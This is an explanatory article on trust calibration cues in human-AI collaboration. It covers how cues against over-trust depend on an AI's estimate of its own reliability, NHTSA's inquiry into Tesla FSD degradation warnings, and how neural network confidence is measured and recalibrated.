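# Trust calibration cues that depend on an AI system's ability to predict its own errors

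## How over-trust warnings are triggered

A trust calibration cue is a warning or prompt that appears when a person seems to rely on an AI system too much or too little. A typical cue is a balloon that pops up beside a button when the user picks the automatic option and reads "This choice might not be a good idea." Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed such cues for drones, self-driving vehicles and other machines whose operators repeatedly decide whether to leave a task to the automation.

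To time a cue well, the software has to detect from a person's behavior whether they are relying on the AI. It also needs a reliability estimate, the estimated probability that the AI will get the current task right. Nobody can observe that probability before the outcome is known, and outside the laboratory the estimate often comes from the AI itself. When the AI misjudges its chances, warnings appear at the wrong times.

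### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behavior, such as taking the system's advice or handing it the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers, distinguish the two because they often diverge. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or may trust it mainly because it tends to agree with them. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), however, experiments measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy a tool is and recording how much people rely on it.

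Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to the system's reliability. Users who over-trust the system rely on it where they would do better alone, while those who under-trust it create extra work for themselves by avoiding it where it would do better. Okamura's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, cites an official report that listed a driver's over-trust in the car's automation among the probable causes of a fatal crash in California.

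Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work well for scoring experiments, but they can be applied only once someone knows the right answer. A warning has to come before then, so it has to be based on probabilities.

### Okamura and Yamada's framework

The framework covers a user and an AI agent who work through a series of tasks that either of them could do. For each task the user hands it over or does it by hand. Three probabilities describe the situation:

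- P_auto, the system's reliability: the probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- P_trust, the user's trust: the user's own estimate of P_auto.
- P_man, the user's capability: the probability that the user succeeds by hand.

The obvious definition of over-trust, P_trust > P_auto, is difficult to apply because trust is hard to measure and a questionnaire in the middle of a task gets in the way. It would also count harmless mistakes as over-trust. Suppose a drone succeeds 90% of the time, its operator believes the figure is 95%, and the operator would succeed 75% of the time alone. The operator overrates the drone but is still right to use it.

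Okamura and Yamada therefore bring in the alternative, which is doing the task by hand. They add the user's self-confidence, P̂_man, which is the user's estimate of their own success rate, and define the two errors as follows:

- Over-trust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto.
- Under-trust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto.

An over-trusting user believes the agent is better than they are at the task when it is actually worse. An under-trusting user believes the agent is worse when it is actually better.

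Each definition combines a user's belief with a fact. The software can infer the belief from the user's choice, since someone who presses "Auto" presumably expects the agent to do better, so it never has to measure P_trust or P̂_man. This inference holds only if people choose based on performance alone. A driver who wants to answer messages may let the car drive while knowing that it drives worse. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task, and Okamura's dissertation sketches a fuller version that uses expected utilities instead of success rates.

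The user's choice doesn't reveal whether P_man really exceeds P_auto on a task. That depends on the agent, the person and the conditions at that moment, so the software has to estimate it. When the estimate contradicts the user's choice, the software gives the user a cue. Okamura and Yamada's reason for interrupting the user is that misplaced trust tends to persist, because people revise their trust when they meet new evidence and rarely meet any while they keep making the same choice.

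### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada tested the scheme online with a simulated drone that inspected a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants pressed "Auto" to leave the inspection to the drone or "Manual" to judge a road image themselves. They had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints, and they knew that people get about 75% of manual inspections right. For the first six checkpoints of the main phase, the weather was fine and the drone succeeded 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm reduced visibility, and the drone's success rate fell to 50%. Participants who inspected manually in the storm were right 86% of the time, so anyone who kept pressing "Auto" was over-trusting the drone.

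The software flagged a checkpoint whenever the participant chose "Auto" while P_man was greater than P_auto. It showed a cue if it had flagged the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, so a single flag did not trigger a cue.

Of 194 recruits, 116 got through at least 15 checkpoints. The other 78 steered the drone away from the route and ran out of time. Random assignment had placed participants in five groups: a control group without cues, and groups that received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, the verbal balloon, or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. These are the averages for the part of the storm in which cues could appear:

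| Group | Participants | Share of manual choices | Sensitivity d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Verbal balloon | 29 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is a measure from signal detection theory of how well an inspector tells roads with potholes from roads without them. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signals that the two kinds of road produce. The usual formula is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. When d′ is 0, the reports carry no information. The drone's own d′ was 1.8 in fine weather and 0.1 in the storm, while the values in the table are for person and drone together.

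The verbal cue worked best. With it, the share of manual choices rose from 0.17 in fine weather to 0.63 in the storm, and both that share and the group's d′ were significantly higher than in the control group. Okamura and Yamada suspect that the wording helped, since the verbal cue referred to the user's choice while the other cues only gave an alarm.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, but this need not count against the cue. If people do 63% of inspections by hand at 86% accuracy and leave the rest to a drone at 50%, overall accuracy is about 73%. If they do 22% by hand, it is about 58%. The observed accuracies of 72% and 60% are close to these figures, so the more likely explanation is that small groups and six checkpoints per person provided too little data to confirm a real gain.

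Throughout the experiment, an indicator in the corner of the screen correctly showed every participant the drone's reliability, and the reading dropped visibly when the storm began. The control group, which received no cues, still mostly relied on the drone. Its share of manual choices went from 0.15 to 0.22, which was not a significant change. Okamura and Yamada think these participants may have seen the indicator without working out what it meant for their choice, and that more time might have helped.

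*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), a follow-up, gives that guess some support. Its 70 participants went through three periods of alternating fine and stormy weather, and some received cues against both over-trust and under-trust. Among those who started in fine weather, the group with cues raised its manual share from 0.19 to 0.50 when the storm came and lowered it to 0.22 afterwards, while the group without cues stayed between 0.23 and 0.28. But people who started in a storm and had no cues did adapt by the second storm, going from 0.32 to 0.63. The cues may mostly have sped up what participants would have learned from experience anyway. The tests also compared conditions within each group rather than comparing the groups, so this is weaker evidence for the cue than the first experiment.

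### Where the reliability estimate comes from

In both experiments, the experimenters set P_auto themselves by programming the drone to succeed at a given rate. They assumed that the drone would do better than the person in fine weather and worse in a storm, and measurements of people's manual success supported this. The software was given the drone's reliability and did not have to estimate it, so the results show what well-timed cues can do when that figure is correct.

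A real drone has no such setting. Okamura and Yamada put a model for comparing P_man and P_auto outside the scope of their paper, and suggest only that one could calculate P_auto from the agent's sensor models and algorithms. Okamura's dissertation proposes a separate component, a "trust calibration AI", which would monitor the user's choices and derive P_auto from the working AI's system information. Okamura concludes that the question of trusting this component does not arise, because users would not know it exists. But this also means that users cannot discount its estimates. An estimate that is too high prevents a warning that was due (a missed cue), and one that is too low triggers a warning without cause (a false cue).

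Many designs estimate the chance that the AI is wrong from a classifier's confidence score. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as road images with and without potholes, and it usually gives each answer a score for how likely that answer is to be right. The interface compares this score with a threshold. For example, it might encourage the user to follow the AI when the score is above 0.7 and to doubt it when the score is below 0.7.

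Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, object that a fixed threshold ignores the person's own chance of being right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the user a 50% chance, a warning against trusting the AI does harm. Their system therefore also estimates the person's chance, P_man. It infers the person's decision rules from 20 practice cases, lets the person correct them, and checks how well the rules do on the ten most similar cases with known answers. The task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In a preliminary study with 30 people, the researchers looked at cases that only the person or only the AI got right. The method identified which of the two was right in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for the 0.7 threshold. In the main experiment, with 293 people, interfaces that used both estimates led to more appropriate trust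 than one that showed only the AI's confidence.

The AI's side of that comparison was still tested under favorable conditions. Ma and colleagues chose a type of model whose confidence scores tend to match its accuracy (a property called confidence calibration), then selected test cases in which the match was exact. The AI got eight out of ten cases right when its average confidence was 0.8, and six out of ten when it was 0.6.

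### Two later designs

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) presents Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator), which determines when to show people an AI's confidence score. In the task it was built for, people either transcribe five distorted characters from an image or leave the job to the AI, a neural network. The confidence score is the product of the probabilities of the network's most likely reading of each character. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to examples with known answers, converts this score into a probability of success, which serves as Pred-RC's reliability estimate.

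A separate model uses the person's history to predict how likely they are to choose the AI with the cue and without it. Pred-RC shows the cue if it would bring that likelihood sufficiently closer to the AI's probability of success. In one case, the prediction was 65.7% with the cue and 34.9% without it, and the estimated probability of success was 85.4%. The cue would shrink the gap from 50.5 points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it. The participant chose the AI, which was right.

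As cues became rarer, people's choices matched the AI's successes less well when the cues were randomly timed, but the match hardly declined with Pred-RC. The evaluation had 52 participants, and the data for random cues came from an earlier round of collection, so the comparison was not randomized. Pred-RC also does not account for how well the person would do alone, which Fukuchi and Yamada name as an important limitation.

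This design depends entirely on the network's score. Fukuchi and Yamada deliberately left two of the four image collections out of the network's training. In one of their examples, two images from the omitted collections scored 0.09 and 0.21, the cue appeared, and the participant rightly did the work by hand. If the network had scored those images at 0.9, the procedure would have steered the participant toward a wrong answer.

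*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a chatbot testbed in which the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness comes from a source other than the chatbot itself. The software computes one number between 0 and 1 for the user's trust and another for the machine's trustworthiness. If they differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the scenario, the software registers over-trust or under-trust and displays a message. Both numbers approximate things the software never observes, and Ding et al. write that "the fidelity of that approximation bounds what the loop can achieve."

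The machine's value started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Human observers behind the scenes then adjusted it by marking good and bad events and entering their severity. The users' starting values came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 sessions opened in "under-trust" before users had interacted with the chatbot, even though the participants had described themselves as fairly willing to trust it. The message for that state tells users that the system performs well in general, but the MMLU score did not justify that claim for the study's hiring, financial and legal tasks.

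The observers' marks caused a different problem. When a participant noticed a chatbot mistake that the observer had not marked, the machine's number did not change, and the log recorded the participant's justified loss of trust as miscalibration. The configured thresholds also called for intervention far too often, at 103 of the 144 logged steps. Ding and colleagues propose starting the trust state from evidence about the type of task, or leaving it undefined until there is enough evidence. The study had only 15 participants, so it describes the testbed and does not support general claims about users. The faulty starting point, however, comes from the design and would recur with any number of participants.

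Some designs don't use the AI's self-assessment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) intervene whenever users report very high or very low trust. This reduced inappropriate reliance, but it also means intervening when high trust is deserved. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) use past outcomes to learn when an AI's opinion is worth following, which requires a record of how earlier decisions turned out.

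Where no such record exists, designers use signals that the AI produces about itself. The most direct is a confidence score, a number attached to each output that estimates how likely it is to be right. Failure prediction uses a score to classify each output as right or wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether an input differs in source or kind from the training data, on the assumption that the AI is less reliable on unfamiliar material.

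## What follows when the reliability estimate is wrong

An AI's estimate of its own reliability can be as wrong as its answers. When the over-trust rule has to use this estimate, P_est, instead of the true P_auto, the software shows a cue if the user has chosen the AI and P_est is lower than P_man, but whether the user needs that cue still depends on P_auto.

### The four outcomes

For tasks that the user leaves to the AI, the rule has four possible outcomes:

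| True situation | P_est below P_man | P_est at or above P_man |
|---|---|---|
| The user would do better (P_auto < P_man) | Correct cue | Missed cue |
| The AI does at least as well (P_auto ≥ P_man) | False cue | Correct silence |

Overestimating the AI causes a missed cue when the error is at least as large as the gap between P_man and P_auto. Smaller overestimates don't cause missed cues. In the storm of the drone experiment, P_auto was 50% and P_man was 86%. Software that rated the drone at 80% would be off by 30 points but would still show every cue that was due, because 80% is less than 86%. If the drone's true rate were 84% and the software rated it at 88%, the error would be only four points, but the cue would never appear. A false cue requires an underestimate larger than the AI's lead over the user.

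The average size of the errors is a poor guide to how many cues will be wrong, because the same error can affect users differently. Suppose the AI has a 65% chance of getting a task right, but the software estimates 75%. A user who would succeed 60% of the time is right to rely on the AI and gets no cue. A user who would succeed 90% of the time needs a cue and gets one. A user who would succeed 70% of the time needs a cue but doesn't get one because of the error. The software usually has to estimate the user's chance of success (P_man) as well, and an estimate that is too low can also suppress a cue the user needs.

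A missed cue lowers the user's chance of success by the difference between P_man and P_auto, which is two points when the figures are 86% and 84%. Since a cue is missed only when the overestimate is at least as large as this difference, the expected loss cannot exceed the error in the estimate. Small errors near P_man can make many cues wrong, but the loss from each is small. The loss is large only when the estimate is both far off and on the wrong side of P_man. For example, rating the drone at 90% in the storm would lower the user's chance of success by 36 points at every checkpoint. However, this calculation treats all failures as equally bad, and on a road even a two-point increase in the chance of a crash would be serious.

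If the software overestimates the AI's reliability, it also distorts the cues meant to correct under-trust. Someone who was right to do a task by hand then gets a prompt to give it to the AI.

### Confident failures

A confident failure is a wrong output whose reliability estimate was too high to trigger a cue. It differs from a missed cue, which concerns the AI's chances of being right before the outcome is known. If the software had missed every cue in the storm, the drone would still have got half of those inspections right, and the other half would have been confident failures.

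The worst case for a warning system is a confident failure, in which the output is wrong, the user relies on it, and nothing distinguishes the task from the many that the AI gets right. The user may learn of the mistake only from its consequences, which for an overlooked pothole could come weeks later, and until then has no reason to trust the AI less. After a correct cue, the user can take over. A false cue wastes effort and sometimes leads the user to replace a right answer with a wrong one, but it at least draws attention to the task.

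No estimate can prevent every confident failure. A user who would succeed on 80% of tasks of some kind does better by relying on an AI that succeeds on 95%, but the AI will still fail on one task in 20 without a warning. The avoidable failures are those in which the AI's true chance of success was low but the estimate was high. These may be common when the same problem causes errors in both the output and the estimate. For example, glare that hides a car from a camera can also hide the signs that something is missing from the picture. Cues based on that camera would then fail most often when the user needs them.

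### An example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a user faces 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are degraded by bad conditions. The AI succeeds on 95% of normal tasks and 50% of degraded ones. Working alone, the user succeeds on 80% of both kinds. Assume for now that the user follows every cue and otherwise relies on the AI.

Always relying on the AI gives 855 successes on normal tasks and 50 on degraded ones, 905 in all. Each correct cue moves a degraded task from a 50% chance of success to an 80% chance, a gain of 0.30. Each false cue moves a normal task from 95% to 80%, a loss of 0.15. If the cues catch a share h of the degraded tasks and appear falsely on a share f of the normal ones, the expected number of successes is

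905 + (100 × h × 0.30) − (900 × f × 0.15) = 905 + 30h − 135f.

| Arrangement | Degraded tasks the user takes over | Normal tasks the user takes over | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relying on the AI | 0 | 0 | 905 |
| Perfect cues | 100 | 0 | 935 |
| Cues with h = 60%, f = 5% | 60 | 45 | about 916 |
| Cues with h = 60%, f = 15% | 60 | 135 | about 903 |
| No cues, but a watchful user | 50 | 0 | 920 |

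When 15% of normal tasks get a false cue, the user does slightly worse than with no cues at all. The cues still flag most of the degraded tasks, but normal tasks are nine times as common, so even a modest false cue rate produces many false cues. Because a correct cue gains twice what a false one loses, the cues help only if more than a third of them are correct. The share of correct cues is 57% (60 of 105) at a 5% false cue rate and 31% (60 of 195) at 15%.

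The balance also depends on how rare degraded tasks are. With only 20 in 1,000, always relying on the AI would give 941 successes. Cues that catch 60% of the degraded tasks and appear falsely on 5% of the others would lower the total to about 937, even though cues with the same error rates helped in the original example.

One remedy is to wait for a second flag before showing a cue, as Okamura and Yamada did when they required two flags within three checkpoints. If errors are independent from task to task and degraded tasks come in long runs, this would cut the false cue rate from 15% to about 4%, since 0.15 × (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.042. The share of degraded tasks caught would fall only from 60% to about 50%, since 0.60 × (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.504. Expected successes would rise from 903 to between 914 and 915. But errors with a lasting cause are not independent. If glare makes the software overestimate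 the AI's reliability at one checkpoint, it will probably do the same at the next, and waiting for a second flag only delays the warning.

The cases so far assume that the user relies entirely on the cues. The last row of the table describes a user who has no cues but stays alert and notices half of the degraded tasks unaided. This user achieves 920 successes, compared with 916 for a user who stops watching and relies on the better of the two imperfect sets of cues. Introducing those cues would therefore lower performance if they led the user to stop watching. Experiments on how people respond to alarms and to silence are relevant to whether this happens.

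Cues and watchfulness can also work together. If the user still notices half of the degraded tasks, and the cues catch 60% of the ones the user would overlook, the total is about 922, only two more than the user achieved alone. If the user notices fewer than about 31% of the degraded tasks unaided, the total drops below 920. The gain also disappears if the cues catch every task the user would have noticed, because the two together then catch no more than the cues alone, and the total is 916 again.

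### Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that drives the car while a person supervises and stays ready to take over. It uses only cameras to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, is investigating whether this software detects glare, fog and dust and warns drivers in time.

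The alert has the same purpose as a cue against over-trust. However, NHTSA's published documents do not describe any comparison with the driver's ability, so the alert appears to depend only on how well FSD can see.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in which Tesla's FSD had been in use in reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to such conditions. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The notice that closed the first phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defined the problem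 more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately."

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred." An alert that comes too late for the driver to act on is no more useful than no alert, even though a log would record it as a warning. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

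These accounts fit the pattern of a confident failure, in which the system makes an error without giving the user a useful warning. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA added that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. NHTSA has not published the software's internal estimates from the time. The software may have rated the view as good, or it may have detected the problem but applied too lax a threshold for the alert.

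Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to its opening notice for the engineering analysis (2026), the agency was concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated" and planned to examine six more recent incidents.

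Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras' view. In the example above, better vision would reduce the number of degraded tasks, and better degradation detection would catch more of those that remain. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds of its detection software because of photon counting. If the cameras still failed in certain conditions, a looser threshold could offset some of the benefit.

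NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026 contains 24 requests, and several of them concern the quantities in the 1,000-task example. For two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, the agency asks for the numbers of true positives (correct cues), false positives (false cues), true negatives (correct silences) and false negatives (missed cues). It also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

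NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real cases. A missed warning can lead to a death, while a false one may take only a moment of the driver's attention. Drivers could therefore benefit from alerts that are correct much less often than the one in three in the example, provided they keep heeding them.

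The agency is also looking at how noticeable the alerts are and what drivers expect of the system. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the studies and reasons behind that decision. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions." Drivers who believe this have less reason to watch for bad visibility themselves, so they depend more on the alert.

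NHTSA has also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us," which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that Tesla's own analysis showed radar catching hazards that cameras miss. But the document is not public, and Electrek acknowledges that its contents are unknown.

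Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those about alert thresholds and the trade-off between false and missed detections. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to September 23. The request for the four counts kept its August deadline. The memo, dated August 6, is the latest document found in the public file. No published reply from Tesla, recall, or notice closing the case has been found, so the investigation appears to be open as of December 2026.

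An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case without action or seeks a recall, and the agency has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier investigation, into Tesla's simpler Autopilot system, ended after a recall to strengthen the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention.

The nine crashes are evidence that drivers have gone without a timely warning in conditions that the system should recognize. Their number doesn't measure how often this happens, because NHTSA selected only cases that ended in a crash, leaving out drives on which an alert came in time and drives on which the system missed the danger but nothing happened. NHTSA also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying them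 consistently. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) raised the problem of crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the event.

The crashes do not establish over-trust either, since the drivers might have done no better by hand. Glare and fog impair human sight too, so P_man falls along with P_auto, and the published notices do not compare the two. Tesla's counts of correct, false and missed detections would give the error rates of its software. Judging whether the alerts help would also require data on how well drivers manage in the same conditions and how many still watch the road.

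## Confidence calibration in neural network classifiers

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence scores and its success rates. Training a neural network to classify does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. A rule that compares the score with the user's chance of success treats the score as a probability, so poor calibration makes the rule overestimate or underestimate the AI's chance of success.

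### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Here Ŷ is the class the network predicts, Y is the correct class and P̂ is the network's confidence in its prediction. In words, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

Calibration can't be checked directly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, for example 15 equal intervals between 0 and 1, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The diagram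 doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps and weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at two levels of confidence:

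| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. When even one poorly calibrated bin could be dangerous, researchers sometimes instead report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

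A designer cannot tell from an ECE of 0.11, or from any other average error, how many cues will be wrong, because that also depends on the user's own chance of success. ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence, which leads to missed cues, from underconfidence, which leads to false ones.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a network that is right 74% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.74 to every answer has an ECE of zero.

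### How the choice of bins affects ECE

If a bin is too wide, opposite errors inside it can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose 34 of the 40 predictions at 0.70 had been right instead of 26. The network would be underconfident by 0.15 on that group and overconfident by 0.15 on the other, so its ECE with two bins would be 0.15. With a single bin, average confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.82, so the ECE would be 0.03.

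Very narrow bins, by contrast, make ECE too high. With few predictions in a bin, its accuracy fluctuates by chance, and because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, the fluctuations add up instead of canceling. If each bin held only one prediction, a perfectly calibrated network that always had confidence 0.8 would show a gap of 0.2 when it was right and 0.8 when it was wrong, for an average of 0.32.

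The distortion can reverse a comparison between networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many versions of one network and found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and classification error, but whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) also warns that the bias of ECE depends strongly on this number. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the difficulty extends beyond binning, since no method can guarantee a consistent estimate of a squared version of ECE without making assumptions about the data.

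Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned, so careful studies repeat the measurement with different bins, including bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Many also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. This score needs no bins, but it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Small differences in ECE between two networks deserve little weight because they may come from the binning, but binning is much less likely to explain an increase from 0.02 to 0.20.

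### Where overconfidence comes from

Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this no longer held for the networks then in use. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence had increased more than its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165.

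To look for the causes of miscalibration, Guo and colleagues varied the design of their networks. Adding layers or making them wider reduced errors but substantially raised the ECE. Batch normalization, which speeds up training by standardizing the values passed between layers, slightly improved accuracy and worsened calibration in a six-layer network. The networks were also more overconfident with low weight decay, a regularization method that penalizes large weights to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Calibration kept improving as the penalty increased well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for these factors and left open why the factors harm calibration while improving accuracy.

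Part of the answer is the loss that training minimizes. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For each training example, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 0.010 at p = 0.99. The network classifies the example correctly in both cases, but the higher confidence reduces the loss by a factor of about ten.

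*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) explains that the adjustment at each training step is proportional to the difference between the network's probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Softmax reaches those values only if the logits are infinitely far apart, so the difference never reaches zero and training keeps enlarging the weights.

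The heavy loss from a confident mistake normally restrains this growth. An example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A small network always makes some mistakes on its training data, so very high confidence still leads to heavy losses. A large network can learn to classify almost every training example correctly, after which greater confidence lowers the loss nearly everywhere. That confidence is justified on the training data but not on new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

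Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet became more overconfident during training even as its accuracy improved. After a planned reduction in the size of the training steps, the loss on test images started to rise again, meaning that the probabilities were getting worse, while the share of test images the network misclassified fell from 29% to 27%. Selecting the network by accuracy would therefore have favored the more overconfident version.

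### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidence scores without changing the network. It uses held-out data, which are examples with known answers that were not in the training set. Three methods are common.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to held-out results. For a task with two classes, it replaces the network's probability with σ(az + b), where z is the logit and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It chooses a and b to make the held-out outcomes as likely as possible. The logistic regression in Fukuchi and Yamada's Pred-RC works similarly.

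Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, choosing the step heights that minimize the squared difference from the outcomes. Suppose held-out answers scored near 0.90 were right 75% of the time and an equal number scored near 0.95 were right 73% of the time. The estimate cannot fall as the score rises, so the method merges the two groups into one step at 74%. Because it assumes no particular curve, it can correct irregular errors, but with few examples the steps partly reflect chance.

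Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T before the softmax. Suppose an image has logits 4, 1 and 0 for three classes. At T = 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top class has a probability of 54.6/58.3 = 0.94. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top probability is 7.4/10.0 = 0.74. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Accuracy does not change because the classes stay in the same order. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, and finding it takes a fraction of a second.

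Guo and colleagues tested these methods on images and text. Some of their ECE values were:

| Task | Network | Before | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.019 |
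| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.041 |

Temperature scaling did best overall on the image tasks, although it fits only one parameter. Matrix scaling, a more general method that fits thousands, overfit the held-out data and raised the deep ResNet's ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. The success of a single parameter suggests that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence, which an overall reduction in confidence could correct.

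But Joy and colleagues point out that a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. In the example above, the score drops from 0.94 to 0.74 whether or not the top class is correct. They instead add a small network that sets a separate temperature for each image, based on how typical the image's features are of each class. They report a lower ECE with this method on both ordinary and altered test images.

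### Newer image models

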